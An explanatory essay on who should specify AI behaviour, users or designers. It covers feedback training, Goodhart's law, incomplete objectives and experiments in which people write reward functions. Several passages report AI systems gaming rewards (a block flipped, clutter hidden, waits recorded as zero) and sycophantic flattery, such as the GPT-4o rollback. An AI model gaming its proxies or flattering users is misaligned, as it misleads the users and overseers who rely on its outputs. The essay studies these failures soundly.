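# When End Users Rather Than Designers Specify What an AI System Should Do

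## Who decides what an AI system should do, and how

In artificial intelligence, a specification is anything that defines what a system should do. It may be a written requirement, an instruction typed into a chat window (a prompt), a score that the system learns to raise, or the ratings on which a company trains it. The people or organisations that build the system (its designers) normally supply the specification, but end users, who use the system for their own tasks, now supply part of it too. Patients and office workers write prompts, soldiers ask for tools their army does not yet have, and people chatting with a commercial model give a thumbs-up to answers they like.

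Opinions differ on whether specifications improve when users have this much say. One view is that users know the problem best, because they meet awkward cases that designers never see and quickly notice when an output is useless. The opposing view is that users reward whatever pleases or helps them now, so a system built around their preferences ends up serving short-term objectives that are easy to game. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) support the first view, arguing that ordinary training optimises for preferences that researchers have defined, when it should serve the people who use the model. The best-known warning on the other side is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update in April 2025, three days after releasing it, because, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*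 (2025), the model had started to flatter users and feed their anger and doubts. Both views can be true of the same user. A nurse, for example, may know exactly what is wrong with the ward's software and still ask for a fix that causes more problems the following month.

### From intention to behaviour

A specification begins as someone's intention. That person then has to turn it into something a machine can use, by writing it down or choosing a measurement, and problems start when this version differs from the intention. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) calls the intention the ideal specification and the usable version the design specification.

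*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They wrote a reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to states or actions and whose total a learning system tries to maximise. Their function rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. This height was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted, and it was high when the block was stacked but also when the block was upside down. The arm flipped the block because that was much easier than stacking it.

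*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises the same gap. A function $r^*$ scores outcomes as the designer would. Because the designer's preferences are too complex to state exactly, the system maximises an approximate proxy, $\hat{r}$, and the outcome that scores highest on $\hat{r}$ may score badly on $r^*$.

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 AI scientists and officials, defines verification as checking that a system meets its specification, and validation as checking that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. The Lego arm passes verification but fails validation. The agenda's definition of validation covers the needs of "the user, developer, or society". Users seem well placed to judge their own needs, but they have no special insight into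 society's.

### Three routes for users

Users specify in three main ways:

1. They write requirements or instructions. A travel agent tells a chatbot to plan a week in China in July for a client on a fixed budget.
2. They send urgent requests from the field. A unit that keeps losing vehicles to small drones asks headquarters for a detector within weeks, through the kind of formal request that armed forces call an urgent operational need.
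3. They give feedback that a developer uses in training. A student marks a wrong answer with a thumbs-down, and the company later trains the model on that mark.

The routes differ in how much of the design specification the user controls. Someone writing a prompt picks the words and sees the result in seconds. In an urgent request, the operators (end users who run a system as part of their job) state a need, and procurement staff and contractors decide how to meet it. With feedback, the user only reacts to an answer, and the developer decides which reactions count and how much. The routes that give users more control tend to affect other people less. A prompt mostly affects the person who typed it, while a model trained on feedback changes for everyone.

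### How a model learns from ratings

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is a different objective from following instructions. To close that gap, developers train it further on human judgments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did so at OpenAI with about 40 contractors. The contractors were annotators, that is, people whom a developer pays to rate outputs under written guidelines. The work went in three steps:

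1. Annotators wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and annotators ranked them. On these rankings the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer an annotator would prefer.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts with no annotator watching. The reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

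In the usual form of step 2, the reward model gives each answer a score $r$. Training fits these scores so that the probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, where $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead over B grows.

The method worked, and annotators preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. But the reward model is a proxy for the annotators, who are themselves a proxy for the users. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this. Their annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, the researchers wrote the guidelines and ruled on edge cases in a shared chat room, and none of the annotators could see where an answer would be used.

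Feedback from end users removes one of those stand-ins. It also removes most of what made the ratings orderly, because users are unpaid, have no guidelines, and react in the middle of a real task. Han and colleagues studied the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply, and found that about 0.1% of replies received one. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and counted a reply without a heart as a zero, so a user who got a perfect answer and closed the window looks the same in the data as a user who got nonsense. A heart also doesn't compare two answers to the same question, as an annotator does. Hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and the reward model sometimes marked down correct refusals because users rarely give a refusal a heart. An annotator with a guideline can reward a proper refusal. The researchers left this bias largely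 in place and relied on a separate safety score to offset it.

Besides using feedback buttons, users often respond in writing. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages refined or corrected an earlier request, while 1.25% expressed praise. The researchers argue that such messages are better evidence of what people want than annotators' judgments on isolated questions, because users write them while working on their own tasks.

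In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and asked models to revise them, with and without a comment pointing to the error. A small model fixed 43% of the errors without the comment and 78% with it, while a larger model fixed 86% and 96%. A model wrote the comments, so the result shows how much accurate feedback helps, but not how often real users give it. The gains were similar or larger on real conversations, but there the automatic judge agreed poorly with a human checker. A filter also classified slightly under half of the real feedback as applicable to anyone asking the same question. The rest was specific to the user, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. Such feedback is useful for answering that user but misleading as a general lesson for the model.

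Praise is harder to trust. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found many cases of people praising a model for going along with a jailbreak, an attempt to talk it out of its safety rules, in a dataset from a site where people go to test models. In WildChat, where people mostly bring everyday tasks, the prompts that drew praise were on average the best written. The quality of user feedback seems to depend a lot on why people are using the model.

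### How specifications fail

Suppose a clinic manager sets up an AI scheduling system and asks it to keep waiting times short, which the system measures as minutes spent in the waiting room.

Misspecification means that the behaviour that best satisfies a specification is not what its author intended. The surest way to empty the clinic's waiting room is to book very few patients and leave the rest waiting at home for weeks, and a system asked to empty the room could do this without malfunctioning.

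Underspecification means that a specification allows unintended behaviours as well as the intended one. If the manager says to use the next free slot but does not mention that one consulting room is up a flight of stairs, the system may send a patient in a wheelchair there. The term comes to AI from machine learning, where D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compared it to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and no basis for choosing among them. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. The models scored similarly on ordinary tests but differently on tests closer to real use.

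Prompts are especially likely to leave out requirements. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which people asked to convey a complete instruction through a chat did so only 34% of the time. Models fill some of the gaps. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements and found that models almost always met an unstated one in 41% of cases, but in only 23% when the requirement applied under special conditions, such as a warning about the weather. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because models followed each one less reliably as the list grew. Yang and colleagues think end users suffer less from this than developers do, because a user needs only one good answer and can ask again. But asking again helps only if the user notices that something is missing, and a traveller who has never heard of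 an entry requirement will not notice that the answer omits it.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in ways that do not serve its purpose. The clinic's system might record patients as "seen" when they arrive, which cuts every recorded wait to zero. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and so hides things under tables.

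Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For example, the manager mentions being proud of a plan to double-book Mondays, and the system calls it excellent even though its own records show that Mondays already overrun. Under a popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues, a sycophantic model favours the user's beliefs over the truth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a wider definition that requires no factual error. This fits advice better, because a reply could praise the real merits of the manager's plan and omit the overruns without saying anything false. Neither warmth nor honest agreement is sycophancy under either definition.

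Published accounts of misspecification usually assume that a designer wrote the specification. Kenton and colleagues define misspecification as "a mistake made by the designer in implementing the task specification". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes specification as conveying to a machine what "its designers would like it to do", and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also describes designers expressing the intended behaviour. These accounts apply equally well to prompts if "user" replaces "designer", because the user had an intention and worded it badly. They are harder to apply to feedback. A person who taps a heart means something like "thanks" and is not setting a rule for other people's conversations. The developer who decides to use hearts as a training signal has at least as good a claim to be the specifier. If the resulting model gushes, one can blame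 the users for rewarding gushing or the developer for choosing a poor proxy, and that choice affects any assessment of how well users specify.

### Five tests of a specification

Whoever the author is, five questions help to tell a good specification from a poor one.

1. Does it match what its author intended? The Lego reward fails here. Authors often discover the mismatch only when they see the wrong result, since it is easier to recognise a good outcome than to describe one in advance.

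2. Does it cover the cases that matter? Rare cases can matter most. A travel assistant that proposes a dangerous outing once in a thousand trips has a serious fault that a few trial runs will probably miss. Each user knows some of these cases well and has never met others.

3. Does it hold under strong optimisation pressure? The term refers to how hard a developer pushes a system, or how many alternatives the system searches, to raise the proxy. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weak algorithm may never find the loophole in a slightly wrong specification, while a very good one may. A specification that served last year's model can therefore fail with this year's.

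4. Does it count delayed effects and third parties, the people whom a system affects although they neither use nor design it? A thumbs-up arrives within seconds and comes from one person. It cannot register what the advice does a month later, or to the user's family. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) accordingly separates how highly users rate an assistant from what they think or produce after using it.

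5. Can someone correct it when it is wrong? Rewording a prompt takes a minute. Changing what a model has learned from ratings takes another round of training, and replacing equipment in the field may take a new contract. Correction also depends on somebody noticing the fault, and a user who has just received a flattering answer has little reason to report it.

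## Theoretical reasons why closeness to the problem helps or harms

In the 1940s, economists argued over whether a government could plan an economy, and Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued for trusting the person at the scene over the expert at the centre. He accepted that a well-chosen panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But a lot of useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Planners cannot collect this as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. An AI developer reading average satisfaction scores has the same problem, because the average does not show that one clinic has a consulting room up a flight of stairs.

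Hayek also thought local knowledge was not enough, because the "man on the spot" has to fit his decisions into the rest of the economy. Prices let him do this. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. People who specify AI systems rarely have anything like a price to guide them. If a clinic's new booking rule sends more patients to the emergency department across town, the manager who wrote the rule pays nothing extra and may never find out. Hayek's argument is therefore a strong reason to trust users on the details of their own work, but a much weaker reason to trust them on how their choices affect other people.

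### Sticky information and lead users

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, framed the point about local knowledge in terms of cost. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), he called information "sticky" when it is expensive to move to another place in a form that someone there can use. Some information is sticky because its owners cannot put it into words. Swimmers, for example, stay afloat partly by never quite emptying their lungs, and most don't know they do this. Some is sticky because there is so much of it and nobody can tell in advance which details will matter. Information can also be sticky because the person receiving it lacks the background to understand it.

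Von Hippel cites Teece's study of 26 projects that moved manufacturing technology between countries, in which transferring know-how accounted for 2% to 59% of the total cost, and 19% on average. These figures show that telling someone what you know can be a major expense even when both sides cooperate, though they don't measure the cost of explaining a nurse's job to a software company.

If information is hard to move, it makes sense to solve the problem where the information is. Often users and designers each hold some of it, so the work goes back and forth between them. Tyre and von Hippel followed 27 breakdowns of machines that assemble circuit boards, and found that diagnosis moved between factory and laboratory about twice per breakdown. The engineers found out which facts they needed only by working on the fault in the factory, even though each fact was easy to carry to the laboratory.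 In another of von Hippel's examples, a Danish bakery designing a cake for a British supermarket chain sent the chain five successive versions in three months.

Passing a design back and forth is slow, so firms sometimes divide the task. Customers who needed a custom chip used to describe its function to a manufacturer, wait for a prototype, find the faults and start again. Manufacturers later began to make standard chips whose components were not yet connected, and gave customers software for designing and testing the connections themselves within the factory's limits. Von Hippel explains that $n$ customers need the manufacturer's knowledge $n$ times, while each customer's knowledge is useful only once, so it is more efficient to package the manufacturer's knowledge and leave each customer's with the customer. A chat model fits this pattern well, because the developer packages a general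 ability once and each user adds the details of a particular task. But unlike the chip software, a prompt box does not limit users to requests the model can fulfil.

Closeness helps less with needs that users have not yet encountered. In *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (1988), von Hippel reviews experiments on how familiarity hinders new ideas. In one, 81% of people who had learned a complicated way to solve a puzzle kept using it when an easy one would do, while nobody in the control group used it. His remedy was to ask "lead users", who face a need months or years before most of the market and stand to gain a lot from a solution. He and Glen Urban looked for lead users among engineers designing circuit boards, which were being packed more densely with components. Of those they identified as lead users, 87% already used a newer technique for mounting components, compared with 56% of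 the others.

Urban and von Hippel (1986) report in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products* that a representative sample of users strongly preferred product concepts based on lead users' data. This is decent evidence that some users can specify for others. It also suggests that a developer who averages everyone's ratings will obscure the views of the users most worth hearing. However, the sample was only expressing approval of concepts, and critics of user specification distrust users' approval.

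### When a measure becomes a target

Critics usually start with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse" when someone starts using it for control. Steele stresses that the pattern may be real, but it fails because it depended on the institutions in place when people collected the data. For example, thumbs-ups might be a good sign of useful answers until someone trains a model to get them.

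A more popular version runs "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That is too sweeping, since plenty of measures survive being targets, and mathematicians have tried to work out which ones do. Write the measure as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between the two. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of $\xi$, which means how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds the good case: if extreme values of $G$ are more common than extreme values of $\xi$, optimisation stays useful.

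Suppose a model writes thousands of replies to the same question, of which one in ten thousand is brilliant and one in a hundred is blatant flattery. If users rate both equally highly, nearly all the top-rated replies will be flattery. A developer who compares only three or four replies will seldom see this problem, so it depends heavily on how many replies are searched.

Earlier proofs assumed that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, which is implausible for usefulness and flattery. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that dependence makes no essential difference when extreme values of both are rare. They also construct a case where over-optimisation occurs when the discrepancy has a heavy tail and the goal does not.

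A small discrepancy can also do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that passes a stepping stone on the way to a final goal, where it receives a fixed reward of $M$. It must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives a reward of just $M/20$ for each moment on the stepping stone, the system does best to stay there for good, because the large reward comes too rarely to make up for leaving. If the system could reach the final goal often, say every ten moments, it would do better to move on. Users tend to give feedback on the steps they can see, so students who tap a heart after every encouraging hint could end up with a tutor that gives hints forever.

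### Paying for the part that shows

Economists had studied a similar problem in pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants two things from a worker but can measure only one. For example, a homeowner who hires a builder to renovate a house can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but attention to detail and helpful advice are much harder to measure.

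Let $t_1$ be the effort that goes into the unmeasured task and $t_2$ the effort that goes into the measured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that:

- effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on the other, so the builder's cost depends only on the total, $t_1 + t_2$;
- the builder will do a certain amount of work without any bonus;
- the unmeasured task is essential, so the job is worth nothing if $t_1 = 0$.

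If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time, only time spent on speed earns extra money, so the builder puts every hour into speed and the job becomes worthless. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus, even though the homeowner could measure punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare this to the dispute over paying teachers by test scores, in which opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

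User ratings look a lot like the bonus. They capture whether a reply was pleasant and seemed helpful, but often miss whether it was true. Even if a language model has no limited stock of effort to divide, it still faces a trade-off when leaving out the flaw in someone's business plan earns a better rating than mentioning it.

A better objection is that, in the model itself, the best bonus is larger when effort on one task makes the other easier. Clear writing may work this way, since users enjoy it and it helps them spot mistakes. The result therefore applies to qualities that compete with the ones users reward, and it gives no reason to ignore ratings altogether. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. A developer could similarly let users rate tone and layout while specialists check the facts.

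### Users who choose what they don't want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study people whose choices are a poor guide to their own wishes. They compare them to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host won't refill it.

In their model, a user looks through a stream of items such as videos. Each item has a probability $p$ of hooking the user's impulsive side, and then the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to continue. It gets an average value $v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability $q$ that it still wants more. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The reflective side foresees all this when deciding whether to open the app, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat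 its preferences as the user's real ones. If the user takes part, the expected number of items $T$ and the expected benefit $S$ are

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

Some numbers make the problem plain. Take $v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$:

| Change to the content | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| None ($p = 0$) | 2 | 4 |
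| Holds the user's real interest for longer ($q = 2/3$, $p = 0$) | 3 | 6 |
| Harder to put down ($p = 0.5$) | 3 | 3 |
| Much harder to put down ($p = 0.8$) | 6 | 0 |

A company that sees only the number of items cannot tell the second row from the third. If it can change only how hard the content is to put down, it will keep increasing that until it reaches the last row, where the user would do just as well without the app. If it goes any further, the user quits, which looks to the company like a devoted customer leaving for no reason.

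The company in this model sincerely wants to help people, but it mistakenly infers what they want from what they do. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in working for the user would make the same mistake if it had only the same data. Putting the user in charge of the software would therefore not solve the problem, but letting the user write the instructions might, since someone who types "no more than ten minutes of this" is presumably using the reflective side. The model is a much stronger argument against learning from behaviour than against prompts.

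Users' behaviour is sometimes a good guide to what benefits them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit when no content is very hard to put down and all of it has roughly equal value. They also assume that the content does not adapt during use, so an assistant that learns a particular person's weaknesses could well do worse than the model predicts. Only experiments can show whether approval and benefit diverge in practice.

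### What a specification leaves out

Even a person with perfectly consistent wishes cannot list them all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a system optimises an incomplete list. In their model, a human wants more of each of $L$ attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only $J < L$ of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the system raises its objective as far as it can.

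If the process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because the system can always reduce it a little more to improve a listed one. This might be tolerable if the lowest level is not too bad, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the human's total utility eventually falls below any given level under two conditions. Going too far in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough.

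One example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers include only the first two in the objective because they are easier to measure. Total utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops. The same thing happens with any other pair.

This sort of result applies equally to designers, since the "human" in the model stands for any designer, but people sometimes cite it against letting users set objectives. Users and designers will both leave things out, and which things they leave out matters a great deal. For example, a hospital's software supplier may forget that nurses wear gloves, while the nurses may forget that an auditor will need the records in two years.

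Users do have one advantage here because they can change their minds quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a human can get steady improvement from an incomplete objective by continually updating it to list the attributes that matter most at that moment. A person rewording a prompt does roughly this. The guarantee requires a system that changes the world slowly compared with human reactions and sacrifices an unlisted attribute only to improve a listed one. Without that second condition, the only way to be sure of avoiding a loss is to switch the system off immediately. The human must also be able to see how the unlisted attributes are changing, and users often can't. Another remedy is to stop the system from affecting anything the objective does not mention. That works in theory, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to protect a large number of things that nobody has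 specified.

### An example with three options

The two sides of the argument fit together in a hypothetical example where a hospital ward wants an AI tool to write nurses' shift handover notes. The tool's true value is its local fit (how well it suits the ward's work today) plus its delayed effect (how the notes affect patients and staff later).

| Tool | Local fit | Delayed effect | True value |
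|---|---|---|---|
| A: very short notes that leave out medication changes | 8 | −6 | 2 |
| B: short notes that include them | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| C: exhaustive notes that take a long time to check | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The nurses see only how well an option fits their ward, while the designer sees only its delayed effects. At first the choice is between B and C. The nurses pick B, which is worth 8, and the designer picks C, which is worth 5. Anyone watching would conclude that the nurses know best.

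Then a wider search turns up A. The nurses switch to it because 8 is more than 6, and they now have the worst tool of the three. The designer stays with C. The nurses know as much as before, but the search has found a tool whose faults lie in what they don't know. Someone who used both kinds of knowledge would pick B both before and after the wider search.

They wouldn't need much of the second kind. If the nurses gave delayed effects just over a quarter of their proper weight, they would prefer B to A, and a designer who gave local fit just over a quarter of its proper weight would prefer B to C. At least with these numbers, a little consultation can give most of the benefit of full knowledge.

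The numbers were chosen to produce this result, and others could easily reverse it. Suppose the options also include a tool D that makes nurses fill in forty fields for every patient, with a local fit of −5 and a delayed effect of 9, for a true value of 4. The designer now switches from C to D and does worse than before, while the nurses would reject D. Searching through more options can therefore lead anyone who sees only part of the value to a worse choice.

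### Where user specification should work

Together, the models predict that user specification works best when the effects of a choice are quick and visible and fall on the user, and when optimisation pressure is weak. Quick and visible effects give users a chance to notice an omission and correct it. When the effects fall on the user, there is no need for an equivalent of Hayek's prices to convey how the choice affects other people. Under weak optimisation pressure, the system is unlikely to find an option like A.

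An ordinary prompt often meets all these conditions. Someone who asks for a shorter email can read the result at once, and is usually the person who suffers if it is bad. An urgent request from a military unit meets some of them. The operators know the danger and bear it themselves, but the costs of training and repair come later and may fall on others. Training a model on thumbs-up ratings looks the least promising, because the developer optimizes heavily for a signal from people who bear only a small part of the effects.

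The models also suggest that it isn't always necessary to choose between users and designers. The firms von Hippel studied did well by moving work between the two, or by dividing it so that each side made the decisions it knew about.

Theory cannot establish how large any of these effects is in practice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility eventually falls, but that could happen after ten rounds of optimisation or ten million. The results on Goodhart's law depend on how often a measure goes badly wrong, which has to be found empirically. Kleinberg and colleagues show that data on how long people stay on an app cannot reveal whether it is serving them. None of the models estimates how much a typical designer fails to know about a typical user's work, or how well people write rewards when given the chance. The same equations should favour users by a wide margin if designers miss a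 great deal and systems optimise only a little, and favour designers if the reverse is true.

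## Experiments in which people write the specification

Researchers have tested how well people write specifications by asking both experts and beginners to try. Experts are the standard of comparison because users only need to do better than the designers who would otherwise do the job. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports on 30 experts in reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Most were graduate students at American research universities. Each had an hour to train a simulated creature, called the agent, as well as they could, and the ten best results earned a bonus.

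### The agent that only drinks

The game, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. A run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only if it is standing at the food and isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and once thirsty, it must return to the water before it can eat again. The true measure of success is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

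Participants wrote a reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of the agent being hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have copied the true measure, which was 1 when the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and every available learning algorithm could have learned from it. All but one participant added something else, such as a bonus for not being thirsty. Such bonuses are common in reinforcement learning because they often help an agent learn faster.

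When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the experts' reward functions worked, but only 47% still worked when food and water were in opposite corners. The other 53% failed to encode the task, because an agent that maximised the reward would not stay as well fed as it could.

One participant chose −0.05 for an agent that was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 if it was only hungry, 0.5 if it was only thirsty, and 1 if it was neither. As a ranking of situations, this is hard to fault. But compare an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking with one that walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back. On the grid this participant used, the walk takes three steps in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest. A rough calculation, which ignores the time limit and counts later rewards in full, gives these averages:

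| Behaviour | Reward per step | Steps without hunger |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps drinking | 0.45 | 0% |
| Walks to food three steps away | 0.62 | 53% |
| Walks to food nine steps away | 0.39 | 23% |

When the food is near, the agent earns more by fetching it. When the food is far away, the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before getting thirsty and having to turn back, so it earns more by staying at the water and never eating.

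Most of the experts (83%) chose their numbers by judging each situation separately, giving the best one the highest number, the worst one the lowest, and the others numbers in between. But a learner maximises its total over a whole run, so repeatedly collecting half a point for ever beats travelling to collect a full point. Only 30% of the experts mentioned totals. The participant who chose the numbers above was one of them, and had even remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea. This mistake is much like the stepping-stone problem in the theoretical work, and trained people made it within an hour.

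Booth and colleagues add that earlier research found the same short-sightedness in untrained people who taught a learner through feedback. The mistake therefore seems to come from how people naturally think about rewards, and a technical education doesn't reliably prevent it.

### Fitting the reward to one learner

The experts tried about four reward functions each, often changing the learning algorithm and its settings at the same time. Afterwards, the researchers trained three standard algorithms on every function. They could check 22 of the experts for overfitting, meaning tailoring a reward function too closely to one learner. For 15 of them (68%), a function the expert had tried and rejected did much better than the final choice with at least one standard algorithm. One expert's rejected function produced about 138,000 steps without hunger during training, compared with about 1,000 for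 the final choice.

Simulations without participants suggested the same thing. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed with them, then changed one setting of the learner and ranked the functions again. The two rankings had very little in common. One function worked more than seven times as well when the learner gave less weight to distant rewards. Similarly, a prompt that a user has spent weeks refining on one model may not be the best one for its successor.

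The 53% figure is not an estimate of how often professional designers fail. Real projects last longer than an hour, and their teams have more chances to notice a starving agent. The game also placed the food and water at random each time someone trained a new agent, so a participant who trained only a few might never have seen the hardest layout. But the experts' task was easier in one respect, because the researchers told them exactly what counted as success, while a designer building an assistant for nurses has to find that out first.

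### People without AI training

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) gave a related task to people recruited online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. In the main experiment, 15 people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a machine stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger without running out of battery. For each video, they tried to write a specification that would produce the same behaviour. They did this once with goals, by choosing which facts should be true at the end, and once with rewards, by filling in a grid of scores for taking a given action while a given fact was true.

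The researchers expected goals to be easier than rewards, but participants got only 18% of the goals right, compared with 47% of the rewards. The researchers also counted overspecification, where a specification is correct but contains more than it needs.

| Result | Goals | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with nothing superfluous | 4% | 2% |
| Correct but overspecified | 13% | 36% |
| Correct but underspecified | Counted as wrong | 9% |
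| Wrong | 82% | 53% |

Most of the faulty goals included a condition that had been true only partway through the task. A participant might see the robot pick up the suitcase, carry it across the room and put it down, and then list "the robot is holding the suitcase" among the facts that should be true at the end, even though the robot can't be holding a suitcase it has put down. The participants were describing a procedure when they were asked for a result. This mistake causes fewer problems with rewards, because rewarding an intermediate step need not make the final state impossible.

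In a follow-up, Rani and colleagues added animations to the videos that showed when a fact stopped being true. Now 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct. Only five people took part, so the exact figures mean little, but the rise from 18% suggests that a good display can matter more than the choice between goals and rewards. In another version, 15 new participants scored facts without linking them to actions, and got 67% right with either method.

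Participants preferred specifying goals by a wide margin, even though they had done worse with goals than with rewards in the main experiment. They took about 80% longer to specify rewards and found it more tiring, and 87% said that goals were easier to specify. People may therefore be poor judges of how well they have specified something.

A separate group of 15 people did the reverse task: they read a correct specification and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They picked the right video 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. Choosing from three options is easier than filling in an empty form, so the gap between the two tasks partly reflects their format.

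These two experiments can't show whether designers or users write better rewards, because the two groups had different tasks. The experts had to write one function that worked for every layout of a world with random events, starting from a definition of success. The beginners had to reproduce a behaviour they had just watched, in a world without random events, and they could attach scores to particular actions. It is therefore a coincidence that 47% of the experts' reward functions were valid in the hardest layout and 47% of the beginners' were correct. A fair comparison would give both groups the same task.

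### Users filtering their own comments

Neither study let people draw on what users know best, which is their own needs, because the researchers supplied the objective. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, let users supply it. They asked 37 people with no programming experience to imagine that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had attracted a flood of comments. Each person marked 100 real comments as ones to keep or remove, and these marks became the standard for judging that person's filters. The participants then spent 15 minutes on each of three ways to build a filter, in random order:

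- labelling more comments, from which a program learned to predict their choices;
- writing rules based on keywords, with help from a tool that suggested similar phrases;
- describing in a prompt what they wanted GPT-4, in a version from late 2023, to remove.

The participants disagreed a lot about what to remove. For half of the comments, at most 75% of the people who judged each one supported the majority view, so any single filter would have gone against the wishes of at least a quarter of them. This is a strong reason to let users specify what to remove, since better designers could not have eliminated the disagreement.

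Prompts had the highest recall, the share of unwanted comments that a filter catches. They were about 20 percentage points ahead of labelling and 23 ahead of rules. A typical participant wanted to remove 35 comments in 100, so a prompt caught seven or eight more of them than the other methods did. Prompts were no better than rules on precision, the share of removed comments that the person wanted to remove. Overall accuracy was about the same for all three methods, because prompts also removed more comments that people wanted to keep. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the user would rather read a few insults or lose a few harmless remarks.

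On average, participants writing prompts reached 95% of their best combined score for precision and recall within five minutes and gained little from the remaining ten. They tended to add new categories of unwanted comment, which was easier than making the existing categories more exact. Some saw mistakes that they did not know how to fix. One participant's filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", apparently because of an instruction about harmful descriptions. Another participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the model still let it through.

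A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but people would still find it hard to explain where a mild insult becomes a nasty one. Several participants had only an intuitive sense of what they disliked, and they found labelling easiest because it let them react to one comment at a time. Those who wanted to avoid a specific topic, such as a bombing that had affected them personally, found keyword rules more useful. Wang and colleagues asked which method people would want in real life and found no clear favourite.

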